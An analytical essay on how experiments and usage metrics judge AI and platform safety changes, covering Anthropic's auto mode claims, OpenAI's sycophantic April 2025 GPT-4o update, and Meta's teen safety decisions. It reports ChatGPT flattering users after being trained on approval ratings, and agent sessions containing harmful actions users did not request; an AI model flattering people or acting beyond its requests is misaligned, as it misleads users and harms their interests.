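Comparing auto mode users with everyone else could show a 25% gap even if auto mode had no effect. Suppose half of developers ship six pull requests a week and half ship three, whichever mode they use. If two thirds of the busier developers and one third of the others choose auto mode, its users will average five pull requests a week and everyone else four, a 25% difference.

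There is good evidence that busy developers adopt such tools more often. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI, a rival to Claude Code, than those who had created none. Among engineers who tried it, the busier group also had 31% higher odds of continuing to use it.

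Comparing the same people before and after they switch removes stable differences like these, but people may switch because their work has changed. A developer who has just finished months of planning might turn on auto mode to write the code, and would have shipped more that month anyway. Developers also choose a mode for each task. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that they turn off auto mode when working on production systems and check each step by hand. Such careful work probably produces fewer pull requests per hour in any mode.

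The same habit weakens another of Anthropic's comparisons. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If developers use manual approval for their most dangerous work, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods were equally safe.

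Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* describes a tool that tracks pull requests shipped with Claude's help. If the 25% figure comes from that tool, a developer who starts using Claude for code they used to write by hand would appear to ship more without producing more. The article calls pull requests "an incomplete measure of developer velocity", although Anthropic considers them a close proxy for what engineering teams care about.

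Murphy-Hill and colleagues dealt with self-selection more carefully. They used the output of engineers who never adopted a command-line agent to predict what adopters would have shipped without one. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date three months earlier, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that adopters' output was already growing faster than other engineers'. This test can't rule out that something else changed for adopters in January, such as the start of a new project. The study measured the effect of adopting a command-line agent among engineers who already had access to GitHub Copilot in their code editors. It didn't compare ways of approving an agent's actions, so its 24% doesn't support Anthropic's similar figure for auto mode.

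### An experiment that would settle it

Anthropic could have tested the claim when it changed the default in August. For two months, it could have made auto mode the default for a random half of teams and kept manual approval as the default for the rest, with everyone free to switch. The analysis would compare teams by the default they received and include developers who switched, because excluding them would reintroduce self-selection. Randomising whole teams would be better than randomising individuals, since a developer who ships more code also gives colleagues more to review.

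This experiment would raise fewer ethical problems than switching off a weapons filter for half of users, because both modes were already available to everyone.

Anthropic could also invite a random subset of developers to try auto mode. Statisticians call this an encouragement design. Some people will ignore the invitation and others will find auto mode without one, so the analyst divides the difference in output by the difference in use:

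effect of auto mode = (average output of invited group − average output of uninvited group) / (share using auto mode among invited − share among uninvited).

Suppose invited developers ship 4.1 pull requests a week and the others ship 4.0, and 60% of the invited group use auto mode, compared with 40% of the others. The estimated effect of auto mode is then 0.1 / 0.2, or half a pull request a week. This estimate applies only to developers who use auto mode because of the invitation. It assumes that the invitation affects output only by getting people to use auto mode. An email promising higher productivity might break this assumption by encouraging people to use Claude Code more.

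*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to an AI tool that suggests code. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered the tool signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails months later raised that to 42.5%. About 0.5% of the control group also had access, so the gap in use between the groups grew from 8 percentage points to 42. Low take-up dilutes the average effect, just as rare blocks do in a test of a filter. At the smaller gap, the experiment would have needed about 28 times as many developers for the same precision.

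Across all three companies, the tool increased completed pull requests by 26%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Even with 4,867 developers, the researchers couldn't have distinguished a true effect of 25% from one of 10%. A test of auto mode would probably need to be larger. Changing the default might help, because many people keep the setting they start with. That would create a bigger difference in use between the groups than an email does.

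The experiment should measure more than pull requests. If developers in auto mode ship 10% more but spend the extra time repairing damage, they may be no better off.

### Wrong blocks per action and per session

In March, Anthropic ran the auto mode classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. This sounds negligible, but a long session can involve hundreds of checked actions. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of a wrong block, the chance of at least one in 100 actions is

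1 − 0.996<sup>100</sup> ≈ 33%.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first check flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check clears most of them. The table shows what each false positive rate would mean for a session:

| Checked actions in a session | Chance of a wrong block with both stages | Chance with the first stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 25 | 10% | 89% |
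| 100 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 87% | over 99.9% |

Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included a denial by auto mode. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure can't show that, because it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

The 10% also isn't comparable with the 0.4%, because Gusto counted the share of sessions with any denial, right or wrong, while Anthropic counted the share of harmless actions that were wrongly denied. Gusto's sessions may have fewer than 100 checked actions, and some of the transcripts may come from sessions that weren't in auto mode. The two companies' employees do different work.

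The figures could differ even if all of Gusto's denials were mistakes and every session had 100 checked actions. A false positive rate of 0.4% would then mean an average of 0.4 wrong blocks per session. About 33% of sessions would have at least one if the blocks fell at random, compared with only 10% if they came in groups of four. Clustering is likely, because a developer whose project uses an unfamiliar server may run into the same rule repeatedly. To estimate its own false positive rate, Gusto would have to count the checked actions and have someone review a sample of the denials.

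Anthropic argues that a wrong block usually requires only "a single retry", because Claude tries another way to do the task. This seems right for an isolated mistake. In an unattended run, though, Claude Code ends the process after three blocks in a row because there is no user to take over. If wrong blocks were independent, any given three harmless actions in a row would have about a one in 16 million chance of all being blocked. But an agent trying different ways to upload the same harmless file could easily be blocked three times in a row, and the developer would later find the work unfinished.

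## The ChatGPT update that won its A/B test and was withdrawn

A randomised experiment could show whether auto mode makes developers ship more code. But an experiment can measure a change in behaviour correctly and still lead a company to a bad decision. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in an A/B test. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

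### What happened in April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks such updates. OpenAI runs automated tests of skills and safety, and experienced staff chat with the model. Then a small number of users get the model in an A/B test, which compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

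*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company called the winning candidate HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account confirms only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Neither account gives the size of the increase, the number of users or the length of the test.

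OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the newspaper the same thing, and three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem without raising it in the formal review. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so nobody could quantify the testers' concerns.

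OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well, and it finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users soon shared examples of absurd praise, such as a reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. In the OpenAI podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen said that only a small fraction of the most active users had flagged the problem. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

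That version, called GG, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, but OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. GG was probably the control in the A/B test. If so, the test compared a very sycophantic model with a somewhat sycophantic one.

Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over its expert testers. That seems right for this launch, but one correct hunch doesn't show how reliable the testers are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers disliked one that turned out fine.

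### The same result, read as a cost

Suppose 50% of users came back the next day with GG and 51% with HH. A team proposing HH would report that it raised daily return by one point. Suppose instead that HH had been the standard version, and a safety team had proposed a restriction on flattery that made it behave like GG. The same test would have shown that the restriction lowered daily return by one point. If the company's guardrail metric allowed a fall of only half a point, the company would have rejected the restriction.

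The measurement would be accurate in both cases. But treating the one-point fall as a loss to users assumes that each extra visit benefits the user. Someone who keeps returning because ChatGPT praises a hopeless business plan may be better off with the restriction.

Other users may have lost something of value when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025. One complained on Reddit of losing "a friend and companion". Whether the change left that user worse off depends on how good the companionship was for them, which can't be determined by counting visits.

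### Choosing the main success metric

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar problem at the search engine Bing, where a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads, which looked better beside bad results. Bing's leaders judged progress by share of queries and revenue, so a team that maximised those numbers would have kept the bug.

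To find a better measure, the researchers broke the total into three parts:

queries per month = number of users × sessions per user × queries per session.

In an A/B test, the experimenter decides how many users are in each group, so the first part can't show which version is better. A fall in the third could mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its main success metric on the theory that satisfied users come back more often. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing weighs revenue against this and other measures of users' experience, since revenue alone would favour filling the page with ads.

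By this standard, OpenAI tracked a sensible metric. Daily return is close to sessions per user, and it would probably have exposed a fault like Bing's, because frustrated users would eventually have stopped coming. It didn't expose sycophancy because users who were flattered had no such reason to leave. A searcher usually knows within minutes whether a result was any good, but someone whose business plan ChatGPT praises may need a year to find out that the plan was bad, and may use ChatGPT every day until then. Return visits are therefore a poor measure of quality when a product's fault also leads users to misjudge the product.

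### Approval in training and in testing

Another problem with the April update was that OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train it. During training, the company scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more like those that score well. OpenAI believes the new ratings and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

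The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will probably get more of them whether or not it has become more useful, so a good score was weak evidence of improvement.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report in which people who worked on GPT-4o said that early versions trained heavily on users' preferences had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet the same versions did far better than expected in users' votes on LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. The model may have improved in ways that the internal tests did not measure, for instance by writing more clearly, but it could also have won votes by telling people what they wanted to hear. Some staff had warned that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe.

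Daily return is a more independent measure, because people have to come back, not just click a button. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on user preferences had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users. That person was describing the training method in general, based on internal dashboards, so we can't tell from the remark how HH did in its A/B test.

### Effects that take months to appear

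A flattering chatbot might please users for two weeks and then lose their trust. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied a similar delay in Google's search advertising. Showing more ads can raise revenue at first, but people who see too many poor ones gradually learn to ignore ads.

This learning is hard to measure because the immediate effect of the extra ads is much larger and changes over time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains Google's solution. One random group sees more ads for about three months while another sees the usual number, and then both groups see the same ads. Any difference in clicking during this last period must come from what people learned earlier.

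With this method, the company has to wait months for any result. Google therefore added a second experiment, in which a new random sample of ordinary users gets the extra ads for just one day. On that day, these users and the long-exposed group see the same number of ads, so a difference between them again reflects past exposure. Analysts draw a new sample every day, which lets them track the learning as it happens.

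They found that people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. If half the remaining change happens every three weeks, the average over a two-week test captures only about a fifth of the eventual change. Suppose HH raised daily return by 2% immediately, but growing distrust of its praise would eventually lower it by 5%. A two-week test would show a gain of about 1%, but the long-run result would be a 3% loss.

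Google's long-term studies led it to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business. A short test would probably have shown the cut as a loss of revenue. Safety restrictions could also look worse in a short test than in a long one if they earn trust slowly.

A longer test might not have counted against HH, though. The people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as most badly affected by ChatGPT used it daily, often for many hours. If flattery makes some people dependent, their use would keep rising, and HH would look even better after three months. OpenAI also couldn't ethically test a model on people for months if it suspected the model was harming them.

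### Novelty and habit

People may also use a new version more just because it is new. When Microsoft changed a link on its MSN home page so that Hotmail opened in a separate window, users clicked it repeatedly, probably out of surprise, and the effect soon shrank. Kohavi and colleagues suggest leaving out the first week of data, or analysing only new users, who have no old version to compare with the new one.

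They also warn that most suspected novelty effects are due to chance. Early estimates are based on few users and vary widely, then settle as data accumulates, which can look like a fading effect. In a 21-day experiment on a change that does nothing, the estimate after one day has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected at the end.

Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which novelty, or users' slow adjustment to a change, had turned a significant gain into a significant loss or the reverse, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain why HH won. A simpler explanation is that many people enjoyed the flattery. However, the researchers' experience came mostly from search and web pages, and novelty may take longer to wear off with a chatbot's personality than with a link.

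Habit can distort a test in the opposite direction. At Bing, a bug gave some users a very bad experience, and three months after it ended, their usage still hadn't fully recovered. Experimenters can stop such after-effects from biasing the next test by assigning everyone to new random groups. But if nearly all users have spent a year with a flattering chatbot, both groups will be used to it, and the group that gets a more restrained version may be disappointed. New users might not mind. A developer should therefore report the effect on new users separately, since it better predicts how much worse off users will be with the restrained version once their expectations have adjusted.

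### Frequent users count for more

Short tests also give too much weight to people who use a product often. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors. If a change made daily visitors 4% more satisfied and the others 2% less satisfied, the average gain across all users would be 1%, but the test would show 2%.

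The bias shrinks as the test goes on, but doubling the test's length only halves it. Very occasional users are the most likely to be missed. Someone with a one in 30 chance of opening ChatGPT on any given day has only about a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test.

Wang and colleagues propose a correction. If *h*(*k*) is the estimated effect after *k* days and the bias is proportional to 1/*k*, then

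true effect ≈ *k* × *h*(*k*) − (*k* − 1) × *h*(*k* − 1).

For example, if a test shows a gain of 1.6% after nine days and 1.5% after ten, the corrected estimate is 10 × 1.5 − 9 × 1.6, or 0.6%. The researchers make the estimate less erratic by leaving out each day in turn and averaging the results.

This correction assumes that the change doesn't affect how often people visit. HH reportedly did, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on the correction. It would also be unreliable for any restriction that drives people away.

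Ratings can further exaggerate the influence of frequent users. If a company counts every rating equally, one person who rates 50 answers has as much influence as 50 people who rate one each. People who enjoy praise may well talk to a flattering chatbot more, and so submit more of the ratings.

### Severe harm to a few people

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it probably had little to do with most of these cases. Researchers also still disagree about how far chatbots cause such crises. But harm of this kind may not show up in an average.

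After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill even without ChatGPT. If an update made people in this group so dependent that they used ChatGPT 30 days a month instead of 10, average use across all users would rise by 0.0007 × 20, or 0.014 days a month, which the company would see as a tiny improvement.

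Counting signs of a crisis directly would be much more informative. If an update doubled their frequency from 0.07% to 0.14%, OpenAI could detect the change with about 34,000 users in each group. Detecting a 10% rise, which would still mean 56,000 more people, would take about 2.4 million users in each group. These numbers assume that the software recognises a crisis without error, and mistakes would make a real increase harder to detect. In April 2025, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so no test, however large, would have revealed them.

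### The "Code Orange" of October 2025

GPT-5 was considerably less sycophantic than GPT-4o. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in OpenAI's targeted tests. Overly agreeable replies also fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

Many users disliked the new model's colder tone, and OpenAI soon let paying subscribers return to GPT-4o. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the New York Times that Turley wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

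The 5% was a growth target, and nobody has reported that it came from an experiment, so it is not evidence that safety drove away 5% of ChatGPT's daily users. Turley may have been right about why growth was weak, but GPT-5 changed much more than safety. Palazzolo and Drew report in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that users complained about GPT-5's colder personality and a smaller improvement in capability than they had expected.

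ChatGPT also faced more competition. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, helped by a popular new image generator, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. Some people who left ChatGPT that autumn might have left even if GPT-5 had flattered them as much as its predecessor did.

Later growth is no easier to interpret. Business Today (2026) reports that ChatGPT's growth picked up again by February, after OpenAI paused several other projects to concentrate on the chatbot. By then, the company had also relaxed some restrictions and let users choose a friendlier personality, so nobody can tell from the totals which change brought people back.

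To separate the effects of tone and safety, OpenAI could randomly give users either a warm or a cool version of GPT-5, with both pushing back equally firmly on delusions and bad ideas. If far more people kept using the warm version, much of the loss to users that seemed to come from GPT-5's safety probably came from its manner, which OpenAI could change without making the model less safe. The company would have to measure sycophancy in both versions, because training a model to be warm might also make it agree more. The experiment wouldn't give anyone a model that encourages delusions.

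### Whether return visits show that a product is useful

In a post after the April episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good, and to improve the tests. Its August post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), says the company cares more about whether people finish what they came to do than about how long they stay, and promises better measures of long-term usefulness. Neither post explains how OpenAI would calculate such measures or how much weight it would give them relative to usage.

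The company still treats return visits as a sign of success. In the August post, it argues that people come back daily, weekly or monthly because ChatGPT is useful. Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that someone who returns after three months is clearly getting something of value. When another interviewer asked Turley to divide 100 points among all possible measures, Turley put "all my points" on long-term retention, according to StationLM's *BG2Pod with Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley*.

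There is a good case for this view. People can easily switch to another chatbot, and many already use more than one, so returning for months is a more meaningful choice than giving a thumbs-up. Three months is also long enough for novelty to fade and for users to discover many of the bad answers. Turley argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for practical tasks such as writing an email or analysing a spreadsheet. They can usually tell whether it has helped with those, and they have good reason to leave if it repeatedly fails.

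The argument is weaker for people who use ChatGPT as a confidant. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. But a measure that counts these people as the product's greatest successes is clearly incomplete.

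A developer could therefore analyse return visits separately for each kind of use. If a new restriction makes people who write emails with ChatGPT come back less often, they have probably lost something useful. If it has the same effect on people who spend hours a day discussing secret messages from spirits, the restriction may be doing them good. To find out, the developer would have to ask these people some weeks later how they are, including those who have stopped using ChatGPT.

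## Facebook and Instagram safety changes judged by their effect on usage

OpenAI treated return visits as a sign that a ChatGPT update was good. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also used such measures, limiting how much a safety change may reduce visits and time spent. Leaks and lawsuits have revealed how some of those decisions went, though much of the evidence comes from people suing the company.

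### Guardrail metrics and their margins

A team that changes a product to improve one thing may damage another without noticing. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify handles this. A team that wants people to play more music might choose minutes of music as its success metric, which has to go up. It might also choose minutes of podcasts as a guardrail metric, because extra music listening that replaced podcast listening would be no gain. For the guardrail, the team only has to show that podcast listening didn't fall by more than a set margin.

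The margin should reflect how much the change is worth. Suppose a social network with 100 million daily users is considering a filter on messages from strangers. With a margin of 0.5%, its managers would accept losing up to 500,000 daily users for the filter. They should agree on that number before anyone sees the results. Otherwise people can call the same fall small or large depending on whether they want the filter. Halving the margin requires about four times as many users in the test, which can tempt a company to choose a margin that suits the size of its test instead of the loss it would really accept.

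Analysts usually check for damage by assuming that the change did no harm, and they report harm only if the data show a significant fall. In a non-inferiority test, the analyst instead assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the change passes only if the data contradict that assumption.

Suppose the margin is 0.5% and visits change by −0.2%, with a 95% interval from −0.6% to +0.2%. The fall is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes losses larger than 0.5%, so the test doesn't rule out a loss beyond the margin. The table compares this result with three others.

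| Measured change in visits | 95% interval | Significant fall? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2% ± 0.4% | −0.6% to +0.2% | No | No |
| −0.2% ± 0.25% | −0.45% to +0.05% | No | Yes |
| −0.2% ± 0.1% | −0.3% to −0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| −0.8% ± 0.2% | −1.0% to −0.6% | Yes | No |

The first three rows have the same estimate and differ only in the size of the experiment. A company that blocks every change that causes a statistically significant fall in usage would approve this change after a small test and reject it after a large one, even though the large test gives better evidence that the loss is acceptable. That rule gives a team that wants its change approved a reason to run a small test.

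Companies also track many metrics at once. Suppose a company has ten independent guardrail metrics, tests each for a fall at the 5% level, and stops any change that fails any test. It would stop about 40% of changes that affect nothing, because 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40. Real usage metrics tend to move together, so the figure would probably be lower in practice. The company could test each metric at the 0.5% level instead, which cuts the chance of any false alarm to about 5% but makes real falls harder to detect.

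Non-inferiority tests don't need that correction if a change has to pass all of them. A change whose true effect is worse than one test's margin allows can pass that test only by luck, and adding more guardrails doesn't make this more likely. But it does make a harmless change more likely to be rejected. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the change has only about an 11% chance of passing all ten. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend making each test more sensitive. Raising each test's chance to 98% would keep the overall chance at 80% or more, but would take roughly twice as many users.

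### Facebook's demotion of posts "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a team then trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and to show those posts less prominently in the news feed.

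The first version made the objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary. The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this second version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first but didn't reduce visits or time spent.

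A company spokesperson told the newspaper that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of time spent. That may be true, but according to the summary, the team tried something else because visits fell.

Neither the summary's quoted passages nor the article gives the size of the fall, so we can't tell whether Facebook gave up a lot of safety to avoid a tiny loss of usage. It is also unclear whether the second version passed a non-inferiority test or just showed no significant fall. If a team tries five versions that all reduce visits, and each test has an even chance of detecting the reduction, there is a 97% chance that at least one version will show no significant fall. Facebook can test changes on so many people that luck may have played little part here, but a team that keeps weakening a change until the fall stops being significant should confirm the result in a new experiment.

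As with ChatGPT, a change in visits doesn't show whether users were better or worse off. Some people may have found the new feed dull, while others may have stopped returning to arguments they didn't enjoy. Users had called these posts bad for the world, which isn't quite the same as bad for themselves. The measured fall may also have been slightly inaccurate, because a demoted post can attract fewer comments and shares, which affects what other users see.

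### Private accounts for teenagers by default

On Instagram, only approved followers can see a private account's posts. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta, gives the fullest account of how the company decided whether to make teenagers' accounts private by default. It quotes short extracts from internal documents, obviously chosen to help the districts' case.

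Instagram researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles in 2019, and almost all of them thought that younger people should start with private accounts. In spring 2020, the company's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made this the default. In August the team predicted 2.2% fewer daily teenage users in five years. According to another internal estimate, private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the default. Only the growth team opposed it, and Meta didn't launch it that year.

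The 2.2% must be a projection, because nobody had run a five-year experiment. The 1.5 million is almost certainly a projection too, since the growth team produced it within months of the first recommendation. The team may have started from short experiments. One internal message said that people who begin with a private account use Instagram "a lot less", which sounds like it describes data. But if the data came from comparing people who chose private accounts with people who chose public ones, the two groups would have differed from the start.

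The 5.4 million a day is an estimate of how many interactions the setting would have prevented. Meta could have produced it by counting the messages that the setting would have blocked, much as a shadow deployment does for a filter. That count would overstate the setting's effect if some strangers would have found another way to reach the same teenagers. The school districts' brief multiplies the estimate by 365 to get 1.9 billion interactions a year, and describes all of them as between adults and minors. But it first describes the 5.4 million only as unwanted, so some may have come from other teenagers.

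If both estimates were right and referred to the same version of the default, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions for each monthly teenage user it lost. That ratio is a useful way to present the choice to managers, and many people would probably accept the trade. But a teenager who wants an audience for their music could miss out on listeners with a private account, at least until they find the setting that makes it public.

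A short experiment can easily miss a loss that builds up over years. Suppose a default applies only to new accounts, a fifth of teenage users are new each year, and daily use falls by 2.2% among those who get the default. After one year, average use among all teenagers is down by 0.44%, which is within a 0.5% margin. After five years, every teenager on Instagram has joined under the new default, and the fall is the full 2.2%. The growth team therefore had good reason to look five years ahead, but the further ahead it looked, the more the result depended on guesses about rivals, later product changes and what parents would think.

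In *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021), Meta announced private accounts by default for people under 16. According to the districts' lawyers, new users saw a screen with the private option already selected and could choose the public one. One employee complained that the change had a terrible effect on teenagers' engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". The complaint may describe an experiment, and it is evidence against the claim that the default would prevent millions of unwanted interactions. But it doesn't settle the matter, because a real benefit can go undetected, especially if the harm is much rarer than visits.

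In late 2024, Meta extended private accounts to teenagers who were already on Instagram. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta accuses the people suing it of using "cherry-picked quotes and snippets of conversations taken out of context". The company says it has put teenagers' safety ahead of growth for over a decade, and cites private accounts as a decision that could hurt engagement. Extracts chosen by opponents can mislead, and the full documents might show better reasons for the delay. But Meta doesn't explain in its reply how it calculated its estimates, or why a change it now presents as the right thing to do took so long.

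Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the 2024 changes by saying that earning parents' trust will be in the company's interest in the long run (Axios, *Instagram overhauls teen accounts with sweeping privacy, age-verification changes*, 2024). If he is right, a forecast that counts the teenagers who leave but not the children whose parents become more willing to let them join will overstate the loss of users.

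### The "Take a Break" reminder

In December 2021, Instagram introduced Take a Break, which reminds people to stop scrolling after a set time. Users had to find the setting and turn it on. Mosseri wrote in a blog post that once teenagers set the reminders, "more than 90 per cent of them keep them on", but he didn't mention how few teenagers had set them.

In November 2025, the school districts' brief cited an adoption rate of 0.45%. More figures came out at a trial in Oakland, California in August 2026, where four states accused Meta of misleading the public about its products. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that an internal document put use of the feature at 1.8% of teenagers at one point. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, gave even lower figures, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety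 tool on by default*. The percentages differ partly because they count different things:

| Figure | Out of whom | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Teenagers who set a reminder | Those who kept it on |
| 1.8% | Teenagers on Instagram | Those who used the feature |
| About 0.2% | Teenagers using Instagram in a given week | Those who took up its tools against excessive use |
| Under 0.165% | Teenagers on Instagram | Those who turned the reminder on and then took a break |

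Suppose 180 of 10,000 teenagers (1.8%) turn on the reminder and 90% of them, or 162, keep it on. Meta could have described the same result as 90% of those who turned it on or 1.6% of all teenagers. The 90% figure suggests that the reminder didn't annoy the people who wanted it. It doesn't show how other teenagers would react, because those who search the settings for a way to use Instagram less are unusually motivated. It also includes teenagers who leave the reminder on but dismiss it every time.

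Under cross-examination, Volichenko agreed that even the low figures meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the low uptake. A parent reading the blog post could easily have concluded that most teenagers were using the reminder.

Low uptake of the reminder doesn't necessarily mean that teenagers disliked the idea. Mosseri testified that most of them "didn't want it", The Jerusalem Post reports. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, blamed the setting, which he compares in Fortune (2026) to an airbag that drivers have to switch on every time they get into a car. Instagram could have tested these explanations by showing a random group of teenagers a screen that described the reminder and asked them to choose, with neither option already selected. If 30% had accepted, much of the low uptake would have been because teenagers couldn't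 find the setting.

Meta turned the reminder on by default for teenagers in 2024, and said in 2025 that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 keep its default restrictions. This figure has a better denominator, but it doesn't show that teenagers like the restrictions, because people tend to keep default settings and anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to turn these restrictions off.

### Why a usage guardrail suits a reminder nobody uses

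Instagram considered turning Take a Break on by default much earlier, but Volichenko testified that it refused because of the expected effect on its main metrics. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that Volichenko thought turning on the reminder and a similar tool by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. According to the school districts' lawyers, Instagram's leaders wouldn't let the team test the reminder as a default because they considered it a "one-way door", since withdrawing a safety feature after launch would look bad. Instagram therefore probably rejected the default based on a forecast rather than a test.

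The team had also agreed to drop any version with "material ecosystem regressions", meaning noticeable losses of growth, engagement or revenue. Suppose the reminder cuts its users' time on Instagram by 5%. If 1.8% of teenagers turn it on, average time among all teenagers falls by 0.09%, well within a margin of 0.5%, or 18 seconds per hour. If everyone gets it and it works equally well, average time falls by 5%, ten times the margin.

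A limit on lost usage makes little sense for a feature whose purpose is to reduce usage. Such a feature can pass only if it barely works or hardly anyone turns it on. Take a Break passed because hardly anyone turned it on. Instagram could have used a different guardrail, such as the share of teenagers who say the app stops them from talking to friends when they want to. That would have detected harm to users without counting every minute of unwanted scrolling as a loss.

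The trial ended early when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories without admitting wrongdoing. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that the settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with break reminders every 15 minutes by default.

### Who sets the margin

Nobody has published a formal margin of acceptable loss for private accounts, but Meta's leaders in effect decided that a predicted 2.2% loss was too much when they declined to launch them in 2020. The people most affected had no say in that decision. A teenager who gets threatening messages from strangers would probably accept a larger loss of users than a manager whose performance is judged on growth. Volichenko testified that if a safety feature caused large declines, several levels of management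 would have to explain them to their superiors.

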